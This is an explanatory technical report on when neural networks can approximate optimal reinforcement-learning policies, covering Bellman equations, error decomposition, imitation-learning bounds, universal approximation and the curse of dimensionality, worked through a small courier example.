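# Neural networks as decision-making agents: when they can approximate optimal policies, and what their behaviour shows about what is inside

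## Policies, values and the three obstacles to optimal behaviour

A neural network is a mathematical function containing many adjustable numbers, and training is the procedure that sets them. Some networks label pictures or translate sentences. Others make sequences of decisions, such as playing board games, steering robots, or operating a computer one command at a time. A network that makes such decisions is a policy, a rule that turns what the agent has observed into an action. This report examines how close such a network comes to the best possible policy, what stands in the way when it falls short, and what good decisions imply about the network's internal workings. The terms needed to discuss these questions come from reinforcement learning, the study of how to learn good decisions from rewards.

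### Markov decision processes

The basic model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the world is in some state, the agent takes an action and receives a numerical reward, and the world moves to a new state. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the reward and the next state depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state. In an MDP, a policy, written π, maps each state to an action or to probabilities over actions.

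An agent that accounts for the future has to add up rewards that arrive at different times. The usual sum is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) interprets γ as a survival probability, with the interaction ending at each step with probability 1 − γ. Rewards much more than 1/(1 − γ) steps away hardly matter, so *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Luo and Ma, 2020) calls this number the effective horizon. It is ten steps at γ = 0.9 and a hundred at γ = 0.99.

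Two functions record how good a situation is. The value V(s) of a policy is the expected discounted sum of rewards from state s onwards. Q(s, a) is the same quantity when the agent first takes action a and follows the policy only afterwards. An optimal policy has a value at least as high as any other policy's in every state, and every finite MDP has at least one that involves no randomness. Its value function, V∗, satisfies the Bellman optimality equation:

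V∗(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V∗(s′) ]

R is the expected immediate reward, P is the probability of the next state s′, and the sum runs over all next states. The expression in brackets is Q∗(s, a). For γ below 1, the equation has exactly one solution, and an agent that has this solution can act optimally by taking the action with the largest Q∗ in each state.

### A problem solved by hand

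A courier works from three depots, A, B and C, and each day either stays or moves on to the next. The courier earns 1 for staying at A or B, 2 for staying at C, and 3 for carrying a load from C back to A. Driving from A to B or from B to C earns nothing because the courier has no load. The discount factor is 0.9.

Suppose the best plan is to reach C and stay there. Then C is worth 2 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 2 + … = 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20. B is one unpaid day from C, so it is worth 0.9 × 20 = 18. A is one unpaid day further, so it is worth 0.9 × 18 = 16.2. We can check the plan with the Bellman equation, which requires that no other action does better given these values.

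| Depot | Q∗ of staying | Q∗ of moving | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 + 0.9 × 16.2 = 15.58 | 0 + 0.9 × 18 = 16.2 | move |
| B | 1 + 0.9 × 18 = 17.2 | 0 + 0.9 × 20 = 18 | move |
| C | 2 + 0.9 × 20 = 20 | 3 + 0.9 × 16.2 = 17.58 | stay |

The plan passes. The right action in every depot pays less today, and a courier who always took the better-paid option would start at A, stay there and collect a total worth 10. If γ is below one half, that short-sighted policy becomes optimal, so a policy is optimal only for a given reward and discount.

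Value iteration doesn't need an initial plan. It starts with a value of zero everywhere and repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. The first sweep gives the depots values of 1, 1 and 3, and the second gives 1.9, 2.7 and 4.7. Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ, which guarantees convergence. The policy can be optimal long before the values are accurate. By the fourth sweep, the best action in each depot is already the optimal one, but the values (3.8, 5.6 and 7.6) are still far too low and take fifty sweeps to come within 0.1 of the true values.

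### Networks as policies, values and models

Value iteration stores one number for each state. This works for three depots, but not for camera images or chess positions, where there are too many states to list. A neural network avoids the list by using a formula to compute the number from the state.

The network takes a list of numbers and passes it through layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, adds a constant to each sum, and applies a simple non-linear function to the results. The most common one is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero (max(0, x)). The final layer usually has no ReLU. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines depth as the number of weighted-sum steps and width as the size of the largest layer between input and output. A network with three inputs, one output,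 depth 3 and width 64 has 4,481 adjustable numbers.

The graph of a ReLU network with one input is made of straight pieces. For example, the function max(0, x) − 2·max(0, x − 1) uses two units and has three pieces; it is flat, then rises, then falls. Dong and colleagues give general limits on the number of pieces. One hidden layer of ten units produces at most 11, while three such layers can produce up to 11³ = 1,331. In the best case, depth therefore adds more complexity per unit than width does.

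The designer chooses what the network's outputs represent. If the network outputs one score per action, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities, it is a policy. If the same architecture is trained to predict the sum of future rewards, it represents V or Q. If it takes the action as an additional input and is trained to predict the next state, it is a model of the environment. *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (Feng and Zhong, 2023) sorts learning methods by which of these objects they approximate.

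For the courier, all three are tiny. If the input is (1, 0, 0) at A, (0, 1, 0) at B and (0, 0, 1) at C, the weights 1, 1 and −1 give a score that is positive exactly where moving is best, and the weights 16.2, 18 and 20 give V∗.

### Hidden states, memory and language models

The courier always knows which depot is which. Many agents lack this kind of knowledge, and a partially observed MDP (POMDP) models their situation. It adds to the MDP a set of possible observations and the probability of each one in each state. The agent sees the observation but not the state.

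A policy in a POMDP maps the whole history of observations and actions to an action, because the current observation may not be enough to choose well. For example, suppose a sign at the entrance to a corridor reads "left" or "right" with equal probability, and only the indicated turn at the far end earns a reward of 1. The junction looks the same in both cases, so a policy that responds only to the current view earns one half on average, whatever its size or training, while one that remembers the sign, which takes one bit of memory, can earn 1 every time.

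Histories grow with each step, so practical agents compress them. Murphy describes two common ways to do this. The agent can take a window of the last few observations as input, or it can use a recurrent network, which carries a list of numbers forward from step to step. The first method fails when the corridor is longer than the window. In principle, a belief state, which is a probability distribution over the hidden states, keeps everything from the history that an optimal policy needs, but computing it exactly is rarely feasible.

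A language model that calls tools fits the same definition. Given a text, the model outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A program samples a token, appends it to the text and repeats. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) divides the resulting actions into ordinary text and structured calls to external tools, such as a search for "Einstein". The search engine returns a page, which is added to the history, and the model's next output depends on this longer text. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) therefore represents the agent as a map from histories to probabilities over actions, with web pages and program outputs as the observations. A chatbot that answers one question and stops is the special case with a horizon of one step.

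Two things affect how far theorems about networks apply to such agents. First, the policy is more than the network. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) writes it as a combination of the language model and a scaffold, the surrounding program that composes prompts, routes tool calls and manages memory, so the same model in a different scaffold gives a different policy. Second, many agents face the corridor problem in text form because they keep only the latest few exchanges in the prompt. *Dynamic Dual-Granularity Skill Bank for Agentic RL* (2026) points out that such a window is in general not a sufficient summary of the hidden state.

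### Regret and realisability

Regret is how far an agent's performance falls short of an optimal policy's. The short-sighted courier who starts at A collects 10 when 16.2 was available, so the regret is 6.2, or 38 per cent of the optimum. Some results add up regret over the whole learning period, and how small regret must be to count as "near-optimal" depends on the measure.

Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, define the excess loss of a learned predictor, which they also call regret, relative to the best function in the class from which the learner chooses. A learner can therefore have zero regret and still perform badly if every function in the class is poor. Realisability, the assumption that the class contains the true optimal policy, value function or model, removes this gap between the best function in the class and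 the optimum. Feng and Zhong observe that most theoretical work on reinforcement learning makes this assumption, exactly or approximately, and so leaves open how large a class has to be for it to hold.

### Three ways to fall short

Statistical theory traditionally split a learner's error into two parts. Approximation error is how far the best function in the class falls short of the optimal one. Statistical error, which Bottou and Bousquet call estimation error, arises because a finite sample represents the world imperfectly. In *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, they added a third part, optimisation error, which arises because the training procedure does not find the weights that fit the sample best.

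Each of the three failures can occur alone in the courier's problem. Suppose a network receives only a code number, 0 for A, 1 for C and 2 for B, and the courier moves whenever the network's output is positive. The optimal rule is then to move at 0, stay at 1 and move at 2.

A network with no hidden layer outputs wx + b, a straight line that crosses zero at most once, but the optimal rule needs two crossings. The best rule it can represent for a courier starting at A is to stay there for ever, which is worth 10. Even with perfect knowledge of every payment and perfect training, the network could do no better, so the failure is entirely approximation error. Two hidden ReLU units remove the error, because 1 − 2·max(0, x) + 4·max(0, x − 1) equals 1, −1 and 1 at the three codes, which gives the two crossings.

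Statistical error can occur even if the courier has that larger network and a flawless training procedure. Suppose staying at C pays 4 on half the days and 0 on the rest, and the logbook covers two days there. One time in four, both entries are 0, so staying at C appears to earn nothing. Even if every other entry is exact, the optimal policy for this logbook is to stay at A, and the courier again collects 10 instead of 16.2. Recording more days at C would reduce this error.

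In the third failure, the network is large enough and the data are perfect, but the training run cannot reach the better weights that the data identify. The network is trained to fit the correct answers, +1 for "move" and −1 for "stay", by gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges each weight in the direction that reduces the squared error. Suppose the two hidden units start as max(0, −x − 1) and max(0, −2x − 1). Both are zero at all three codes, and small changes to their weights leave them at zero, so gradient descent has no direction in which to push them. Only the output's constant term changes, and it settles at one third, the average of the answers. The output is then positive at every code, so the courier moves every day, for a total of about 8.97.

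Real failures combine the three obstacles, and reducing one can increase another. A larger class of functions lowers approximation error but, in Bottou and Bousquet's classical analysis, raises statistical error, because more functions can fit the same sample by chance. They also show that when computing time is the scarce resource, rough optimisation over more examples can work better than exact optimisation over fewer.

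Decisions add a difficulty that prediction lacks. A doctor, in Foster and Rakhlin's example, sees how patients respond to the treatments given and never how they would have responded to the others. Likewise a logbook from a courier who never left B contains no information about the road to C, however many years it covers. Jiao and colleagues give a bound in which this problem appears beside the three errors. It concerns fitted Q-iteration, a form of value iteration in which a network fits the right-hand side of the Bellman equation in each round. Apart from a remainder that vanishes as the rounds increase, the expected shortfall of the final policy is at most

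[ 2γC / (1 − γ)² ] · √( approximation + 2 × statistical + optimisation )

with the errors taken from the worst round. The constant C measures how well the data cover the states and actions that other policies would reach, and it is infinite if the data miss some of them entirely. The factor in front of C and the square root is 180 at γ = 0.9 and 19,800 at γ = 0.99. These are worst-case guarantees and no forecast of typical performance, but they explain why long horizons call for such accurate value estimates.

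### From behaviour to what is inside

If a network overcomes all three obstacles and acts optimally, we still need an argument to conclude that it has a goal, contains a model of its world or plans ahead. In the courier's problem, the policy with weights 1, 1 and −1 is optimal, yet those weights contain no roads, payments or values. Another network could store the whole map and run value iteration before each choice, and someone watching only the courier's movements could not tell the two networks apart. On one small, fixed task, optimal behaviour therefore implies almost nothing about what is inside the network. It remains an open question whether this changes when the tasks are too many and too varied for a memorised list of answers to suffice.

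Bad behaviour is an equally uncertain guide to what is inside a network. *Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) studied three open language models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, as agents on 5 × 5 grids where they could see only the four neighbouring cells. The agents often went in circles, and the smallest reached the goal in 12.6 per cent of episodes. The researchers trained a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of a network's internal activations, to estimate how good each possible move was, judged by the remaining distance on the part of the map seen so far. In 34 to 58 per cent of positions, depending on the model, the probe ranked the best move first but the agent chose a worse one. In under 2 per cent, the agent chose the best move but the probe did not rank it first.

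A probe can extract information that the network never uses, so a successful readout does not establish that the network evaluates its options. Luo and colleagues tested this by altering the activations. Shifting them along the probe's own direction had weak and inconsistent effects on the choice of action. The choice changed more reliably when they used directions learned from how activations naturally differ between better and worse options. In a simulated web shop, a controller built on this method raised the 32-billion-parameter model's average reward from 0.358 to 0.452. Some of the information needed for better decisions was therefore present in the network, though its actions showed little evidence of it.

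## What counts as an approximately optimal policy

Luo and colleagues measured how often an agent in their grid experiment chose the best available move. They could also have measured how much reward it collected, or the accuracy of the value estimates it used to choose moves. People call a policy "approximately optimal" when it does well on any of these measures, but a policy can do well on one and badly on another.

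A policy can have almost optimal value even if it never chooses an optimal action. Suppose depot C has two parking bays, one free and one that costs 0.001 a day. A courier who stays at C and always parks in the paid bay chooses the wrong action every day, but loses only 0.001/(1 − 0.9) = 0.01 out of 20.

A policy can choose the right action almost every time and still usually fail. For example, a climber might choose the right hold 99 times in 100, independently each time, and fall at the first wrong one. The climber would finish a 100-move route with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. To finish 99 times in 100, the climber could make only about one wrong move in 10,000.

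An accurate value function is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good policy. After four sweeps of value iteration, the courier's estimates were still more than 12 too low, but they already gave the optimal policy. The true Q∗ at A is 15.58 for staying and 16.2 for moving, so estimating both at 15.89 is an error of only 0.31, or 2 per cent. But the two actions then look equally good, and a courier who breaks the tie by staying collects 10 instead of 16.2.

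Singh and Yee point out in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* that a policy can have a value close to the optimum and still fail completely at the task. If the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal 50 steps away, then at γ = 0.9 the best policy is worth 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005. A policy that never reaches the goal therefore has a regret of only about 0.005. Dividing the regret by the optimal value reveals the failure, because the relative loss is 100 per cent.

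### The performance difference lemma

An identity that Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved connects individual actions to total reward. It uses the advantage of an action, Aπ(s, a) = Qπ(s, a) − Vπ(s), which is how much better it is to take action a once and then follow π than to follow π from the start. For any two policies π and π′ and any starting state s₀,

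Vπ′(s₀) − Vπ(s₀) = E[ Aπ(s₀, a₀) + γ·Aπ(s₁, a₁) + γ²·Aπ(s₂, a₂) + … ]

where the states and actions are those that π′ produces.

To derive it, we follow π′, record rₜ + γVπ(sₜ₊₁) − Vπ(sₜ) at each step t, multiply each entry by γᵗ and add them up. The value of each new state enters with a plus sign at one step and a minus sign at the next, so everything cancels except the discounted rewards and −Vπ(s₀). The discounted rewards average to Vπ′(s₀), so the sum averages to Vπ′(s₀) − Vπ(s₀), which is the left-hand side. Once the state and action are known, rₜ + γVπ(sₜ₊₁) averages to Qπ(sₜ, aₜ), so each entry averages to the advantage Qπ(sₜ, aₜ) − Vπ(sₜ), which gives the right-hand side.

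Now let π be the optimal policy and π′ the policy under test. The lemma becomes

V∗(s₀) − Vπ′(s₀) = E[ sum over t of γᵗ · (V∗(sₜ) − Q∗(sₜ, aₜ)) ]

The term in brackets is the value the agent loses by taking an action once and acting optimally ever after. It is zero if the action is optimal. The courier who stays at A loses 16.2 − 15.58 = 0.62 every day, so the total discounted loss is 0.62/(1 − 0.9) = 6.2, which is the regret found earlier. The parking mistake loses 0.001, while the climber's mistake loses the rest of the route. Accuracy counts mistakes without weighting them by these losses, so it can be a poor guide to a policy's value.

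### Acting on an inaccurate value function

The lemma also bounds the damage from errors in a Q-function. Suppose an estimate Q̂ is within ε of Q∗ for every state and action, and the agent is greedy, meaning that it takes the action with the highest estimate. Let a be an optimal action in some state and b the greedy one. Since b looks at least as good as a,

Q∗(s, b) ≥ Q̂(s, b) − ε ≥ Q̂(s, a) − ε ≥ Q∗(s, a) − 2ε

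Each action therefore loses at most 2ε, and the discounted sum of these losses is at most 2ε/(1 − γ). Singh and Yee obtained the same bound by a different argument that starts from the state with the largest total loss.

At γ = 0.9 the bound is 20ε, and at γ = 0.99 it is 200ε. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible values are 10 and 100. To guarantee a loss of at most 1 per cent of the largest value, ε must be no more than 0.005 in both cases. That is one part in 2,000 of the largest value when γ = 0.9, and one part in 20,000 when γ = 0.99.

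If the agent instead has an estimate of V∗ and knows the rewards and transition probabilities, the bound is slightly smaller, 2γε/(1 − γ). The lecture notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* (2023) call this version probably loose. It is loose for the fourth sweep of value iteration, where it allows a loss of 223 but the actual loss is zero. But no smaller bound holds for every problem. In the tie at A, an error of 0.31 in Q allows a loss of 20 × 0.31 = 6.2, and the courier loses the full 6.2. The greedy policy is exactly optimal if ε is less than half the smallest gap in any state between the values of the best action and the next best.

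Measuring ε directly requires knowing the optimal values. Singh and Yee note that ε can instead be bounded by applying the right-hand side of the Bellman equation once and recording the largest change in the estimated values, δ. The error ε is then at most δ/(1 − γ). Substituting this into the bound for V gives 2γδ/(1 − γ)², which depends on γ in the same way as the bound for fitted Q-iteration. Both bounds require the largest error over all states, whereas training usually minimises an average.

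### Learning from an expert's demonstrations

Many agents learn by copying an expert. In behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, a network learns to predict the expert's actions in states the expert visited. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains a weakness of this method: the network trains on the expert's states, but its performance depends on the states it reaches itself. Researchers call the difference between these two distributions of states covariate shift, or distribution shift.

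*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) bounds how much worse a learner can do than the expert it imitates. Suppose a task lasts T steps, each step incurs a penalty between 0 and 1, and the learner disagrees with the expert at a rate of ε on the states the expert visits. The learner's total penalty then exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. One factor of T comes from the number of steps at which the learner can leave the expert's path, and the other from the number of steps that may go badly afterwards.

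The climber's expected loss is within a factor of about two of this bound. If the climber is paid 1 per completed move and makes one error per 1,000 moves, the expected loss is 4.9 on a route of 100 moves and nearly four times as much, 18.8, on a route of 200.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a second example, by Kääriäinen, in which a program predicts each output in a sequence from the one before. The program errs 1 per cent of the time in training, where it always sees the correct previous output. When it has to use its own outputs, the paper's formula gives about 29 expected mistakes in a sequence of 100.

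Their remedy is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The learner first trains on the expert's demonstrations. Then the learner acts, and the expert labels each state the learner reaches with the right action. The learner retrains on all the data so far, and the cycle repeats. The error rate ε is now measured on states the learner reaches, so the performance difference lemma applies directly. If no single mistake adds more than u to the total loss, the learner's total loss exceeds the expert's by at most uTε.

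Ross and colleagues prove that after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of DAgger's policies comes within a constant of this bound. Here ε is the error of the best single policy on the states collected over all rounds. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss, which fits the linear controllers in their experiments but not the weights of a neural network.

In one experiment, a linear controller learned from a person's demonstrations to steer a kart around a track floating in space. More ordinary demonstration laps did not reduce how often the kart fell off, because the laps were nearly identical and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling after 15 rounds of about 1,000 data points each.

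In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle, so the cloned player had no examples of what to do when pressed against one and often got stuck there. DAgger gave a smaller gain on handwritten words, where only the previous predicted letter feeds back into the next prediction, raising character accuracy from 83.6 to 85.5 per cent.

Correction by an expert helps only if the learner can recover from a mistake. A driver who drifts towards the edge can steer back, so u is small. The climber cannot recover from a fall, even with an expert's help, so u can be as large as T and the bound is again T²ε.

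### Removing the extra factor without interaction

Foster, Block and Misra showed in 2024 that cloning can avoid the second factor of T without corrections. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, attribute the improvement to the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the learner gives the expert's action.

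A simple case shows how a learner can nearly match an expert by imitating it. Suppose the expert is deterministic and the learner chooses among 100 deterministic policies, one of which is the expert's. A policy that departs from the expert's in at least 1 per cent of episodes has a probability of at most 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, of matching the expert throughout 1,000 demonstrated episodes. The chance that any of the 100 policies departs this often and still matches every demonstration is below half a per cent. If the learner picks a policy that matches them all, its average reward therefore almost certainly falls short of the expert's by at most 1 per cent of the largest total reward possible in an episode.

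This argument doesn't use the number of steps per episode, T. Ross and Bagnell start from an error rate per step and multiply by T to allow for an error anywhere in the episode, whereas this argument uses the demonstrations to limit the chance of such an error directly. The log loss extends the argument to policies that output probabilities, because its sum over an episode measures how probable the learner makes the expert's whole sequence of choices. If every step can give a reward of 1, the largest total reward is T, so the lost reward can still grow in proportion to T, though no longer to T².

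The argument assumes realisability, meaning that the expert's policy is among the candidates. It also assumes that the set of candidates does not grow with the horizon, as when the same network acts at every step. The Mario planner could read the game's internal state and simulate the future, so a linear player that saw only image features was unlikely to be able to copy it everywhere. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) studies this kind of mismatch. When no candidate matches the expert, interaction becomes useful again because it can reveal which of the unavoidable mistakes do the most harm.

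### Continuous actions

The argument also requires the learner to match the expert's action exactly, which it can do with chess moves but will almost never do with steering angles. Simchowitz and colleagues show this with functions on the interval from 0 to 1 whose slope is at most 1. After n noiseless examples, a learner can estimate such a function to within about 1/n, but in the worst case its estimate is still not exactly right at any new point. Rounding the actions to a finite list restores exact agreement, but the rounding errors can themselves grow.

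A learner's errors in imitating an expert can grow exponentially even in a system where disturbances die out on their own. Simchowitz and colleagues build two such systems, each with its own expert and a state made up of two coordinates. The relevant demonstrations involve only the second coordinate and look identical in both systems, so the learner cannot tell which one it is in.

Suppose the learner copies what it has seen, and then a small error appears in the first coordinate. For one choice of the construction's parameter, each step multiplies that error by 1.5 + a in the first system and by −0.875 + a in the second, where a is the strength of the learner's reaction. The first system's expert cancels the error in one step with a = −1.5, and the second's does so with a = 0.875. The learner has to use the same a in both systems. Its best compromise, −0.3125, gives multipliers of 1.1875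 and −1.1875, so the error grows by about 19 per cent per step in either system. Doing nothing at all would be safe in both, but the learner would then fail to copy the demonstrated behaviour.

The general theorem concerns smooth policies that are deterministic or add the same random noise in every state. For some problems, running such a policy for T steps produces an error at least 1.05ᵀ times the error attainable on the expert's states, ignoring constants and up to a ceiling. The multiplier is about 130 at 100 steps and 17,000 at 200. The theorem covers every way of learning from the demonstrations alone, including offline reinforcement learning with a known cost. A learner that knew the system's dynamics could avoid this bound by considering only policies that keep the system stable.

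In simulations of this construction, the cloned policy's error on held-out expert data fell during training, while its error when controlling the system rose. Random actions did better over long runs than any of the learned policies. Diffusion policies, which generate actions by a randomised process that can vary with the state, did better than plain cloning. Action chunking, in which the policy carries out several actions before taking in a new observation, improved them further and avoided the exponential growth in error. Simchowitz and colleagues attribute this to the system's stability, which damps errors during each chunk.

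The assumptions behind these results differ as follows, with constants omitted.

| Result | What the learner receives | Main assumptions | Effect of horizon T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and Bagnell | demonstrations | disagreement rate ε on the expert's states | extra cost at most T²ε |
| Ross and colleagues | expert's answers in the learner's states | no mistake costs more than u | extra cost at most about uTε |
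| Foster, Block and Misra | demonstrations | expert is in the class; exact agreement is learnable | loss scales with the largest total reward only |
| Simchowitz and colleagues, stable system | demonstrations | continuous actions; unknown dynamics; smooth policy with fixed noise | error can grow at least as 1.05ᵀ |
| Simchowitz and colleagues, unstable system | demonstrations | continuous actions; unknown dynamics; any policy | error can grow at least as 2ᵀ |
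| Simchowitz and colleagues, varied data | demonstrations spread smoothly around the expert's path | smooth policies; expert corrects disturbances | error grows at most in proportion to T |

The last row requires no interaction. Small random disturbances during the demonstrations can provide the spread, because they make the expert show how to recover.

### Which states the average covers

Every error rate in this section is an average over some distribution of states, and changing the distribution can change whether a policy counts as approximately optimal. The performance difference lemma shows this when the two policies are swapped, so that the tested policy's advantages are averaged over the states the optimal policy visits.

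The short-sighted courier stays at A and B and drives from C to A. This policy is worth 10 at A, 10 at B and 12 at C. At A, moving once and then returning to the policy is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, an advantage of −1. The courier never leaves A, so no single change of action helps in any state this policy visits. Along the optimal route, the advantages are −1 at A, 0.8 at B and 0.8 on every later day at C, and their discounted sum is −1 + 0.72 + 6.48 = 6.2. All of this gain comes from B and C, which the courier never visits.

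Kakade and Langford turn this into a bound. Let ε be the largest average advantage available on the states the current policy visits. The shortfall is at most ε/(1 − γ) times the largest ratio, over all states, of the optimal policy's visit frequency to the current policy's. For this courier ε is zero but the ratio is infinite, so the bound gives no guarantee.

They propose starting some episodes elsewhere. If the courier starts equally often at each depot, the average advantage available rises from 0 to 0.29, which shows that the policy can be improved. Policy-gradient training without such restarts has the same problem. In another of their examples, an agent on a line of 50 states chooses at random among three actions, two of which lead away from the goal. It needs about 10¹⁵ steps to reach the goal, so it gets almost no experience of the states nearby.

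A high average return can hide rare but severe failures. Suppose a policy is optimal except in one kind of situation, which arises in one episode in 1,000 and in which it earns nothing. If the best possible return is the same in every episode, the policy's average is 99.9 per cent of the optimum. A tester who runs 1,000 episodes has a 37 per cent chance of seeing no failures. If the situation later arises in one episode in ten, the same policy's average falls to 90 per cent of the optimum.

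Some methods that limit compounding error in continuous systems work partly by making large errors rare. Simchowitz and colleagues found that, in their construction, policies whose randomness depends on the state can confine exponential error growth to very rare episodes. Because their measure caps the loss from each episode, these episodes add little to the average. An operator who cannot accept even one such episode would need a different measure, such as the probability that the error ever exceeds a set limit.

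## When a large enough network can represent an optimal policy

The bounds so far limit how much reward is lost for a given error in actions or values. With unlimited data and perfect training, only approximation error would remain. Can we always make that error as small as we like by using a larger network?

If the number of states is finite, a large enough network can represent an optimal policy exactly. Each hidden ReLU unit computes the same weighted sum of the inputs, chosen so that no two states share a value, and the units combine to form a zigzag line that passes through the required outputs. This takes at most one hidden unit per state, so the network is equivalent to a lookup table. For states that vary continuously, such as a robot's joint angles, we need a result about functions of continuous inputs.

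### The universal approximation theorem

The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) proves the theorem in the following form. Let σ be the activation function, which each hidden unit applies to its weighted sum, and suppose that σ is piecewise continuous and bounded on every bounded interval. If σ is not a polynomial, then for every continuous function f of d real variables, every closed and bounded set K of inputs and every ε > 0, there is a network g with one hidden layer such that

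|f(x) − g(x)| < ε for every x in K.

This fails if σ is a polynomial. With σ(x) = x², for example, every such network computes a polynomial of degree at most 2, however wide it is.

George Cybenko's 1989 theorem covers sigmoidal activations, which level off at 0 on one side and 1 on the other. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) presents it as one of the foundational versions of the universal approximation theorem. *Addressing common misinterpretations of KART and UAT in neural network literature* (2024) credits Leshno, Lin, Pinkus and Schocken with the exact condition, which is that the activation function is not a polynomial.

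For ReLU networks with one input, a short proof joins equally spaced points on the graph of f with straight lines. If the slope of f stays between -1 and 1 and there are N pieces between 0 and 1, the result is within 1/(2N) of f. Each piece needs one ReLU unit, so 50 units give an error of at most 0.01. For several inputs, the proof builds f from functions of one variable, each applied to a weighted sum of the inputs.

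The theorem does not limit the size of the network, and *A closer look at the approximation capabilities of neural networks* (2020) points out that the number of hidden units required can be arbitrarily large. For example, a network with a single hidden layer needs about a thousand ReLU units to approximate a wave that swings between 1 and −1 a thousand times, because each straight piece of its output can cross zero only once. The theorem also guarantees nothing for inputs outside K.

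The theorem also takes f as given and involves no data or training procedure. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* gives an extreme example of a small network that can represent a function but is impractical to train. It constructs an activation function whose graph contains every polynomial with rational coefficients, one after another. A single hidden unit with this activation can approximate any continuous function of one variable to any accuracy, because its weights only have to select the right stretch of the graph. However, no practical algorithm can find those weights efficiently.

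### Why an optimal policy can jump

The theorem requires a continuous function, and optimal policies often aren't continuous. Suppose a walker stands at position x on a path of length 1 and must choose between the shelters at its two ends. The reward is 1 minus the distance walked, so going left is worth 1 − x and going right is worth x. These Q-values change smoothly with x, but the optimal probability of going right jumps from 0 to 1 at the midpoint, where the Q-values cross.

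The output of a ReLU network is continuous, and its value at the midpoint differs from 0 or from 1 by at least one half. The largest error near the midpoint therefore cannot fall below one half for a network of any size, so no network approximates this policy in the theorem's sense.

The lost reward can still be as small as we like. Let the probability of going right rise in a straight line from 0 at x = 0.5 − h to 1 at x = 0.5 + h. Two ReLU units are enough:

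p(x) = [ max(0, x − 0.5 + h) − max(0, x − 0.5 − h) ] / (2h)

At a distance u from the midpoint, the wrong choice reduces the reward by 2u, and the walker makes it with probability (h − u)/(2h). The average loss over all starting positions is h²/3, which is 0.0033 for h = 0.1 and 0.000033 for h = 0.01, compared with an optimal average reward of 0.75. A narrower ramp needs larger weights but no additional units.

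The loss is so small because the walker mixes two actions that are almost equally good near the jump. A driver heading for a tree cannot mix actions in this way. Suppose the best steering angle jumps from −1 (left) to 1 (right) as the starting position x passes 0.5, and any angle between −0.5 and 0.5 hits the tree. If a network outputs a single angle that rises linearly from −1 to 1 over the same band, the driver crashes whenever x is in the middle half of the band, which has width h. The crash probability therefore falls only in proportion to h and never reaches zero, because a continuous output must pass through the dangerous angles.

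Ties cause another difficulty because they leave no single correct output. At the midpoint, for example, both of the walker's actions are optimal. *Universal Approximation of Parametric Optimization via Neural Networks* (2023) handles jumps and ties by replacing the optimal policy with a continuous, piecewise linear target, and derives conditions under which the resulting error tends to zero.

With finitely many actions, a network can avoid the jump by representing Q∗, and the agent then picks the action with the largest value. If the reward and the distribution of the next state vary continuously with the current state, every round of value iteration produces a continuous function. On a closed and bounded set of states, these functions converge uniformly to Q∗, so Q∗ is also continuous. By the universal approximation theorem, some network is within ε of Q∗ everywhere on this set, and its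 greedy policy loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) in value compared with the optimal policy. In this setting, then, a large enough network can always represent a near-optimal policy, but that network may be far too large to build.

### The curse of dimensionality

The simplest way to approximate a function of several variables is to divide its domain into cells and store one value for each. Dividing each of n variables into k intervals gives kⁿ cells. A robot arm with seven joints, each with a position and a velocity, has 14 state variables and so needs k¹⁴ cells.

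| State variables | Cells with 10 divisions each | Cells with 20 divisions each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| 6 | 1 million | 64 million |
| 14 | 10¹⁴ | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ |

This exponential growth is the curse of dimensionality, and smoothness reduces it. If f has k bounded derivatives, certain networks can reach an error of ε with about ε^(−d/k) parameters, according to a bound in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*. At ε = 0.1 and d = 14, ignoring constants, that is 10¹⁴ parameters for k = 1, 10⁷ for k = 2 and 100 for k = 7. Few control problems have value functions with seven bounded derivatives, since taking the larger of two Q-values usually leaves a kink where they cross.

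Finding the values also takes a lot of computation. Beck, Jentzen and colleagues (2023), in *Nonlinear Monte Carlo methods with polynomial runtime for Bellman equations*, cite Chow and Tsitsiklis's result that when the states fill a d-dimensional cube, any method that uses no randomness needs at least on the order of ε^(−2d) operations to solve the Bellman equation to within ε. For the robot arm at ε = 0.1, that is about 10²⁸ operations.

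John Rust tried to avoid the curse of dimensionality by running value iteration on randomly chosen states. He used random samples because the error of their average doesn't depend on the number of variables. Ten thousand samples estimate an average to within about 1 per cent of the standard deviation, whether the state has one variable or a thousand. But Beck and colleagues report a later proof by Bray that Rust's method avoids the curse only when almost all the state variables behave like random numbers drawn independently of the past.

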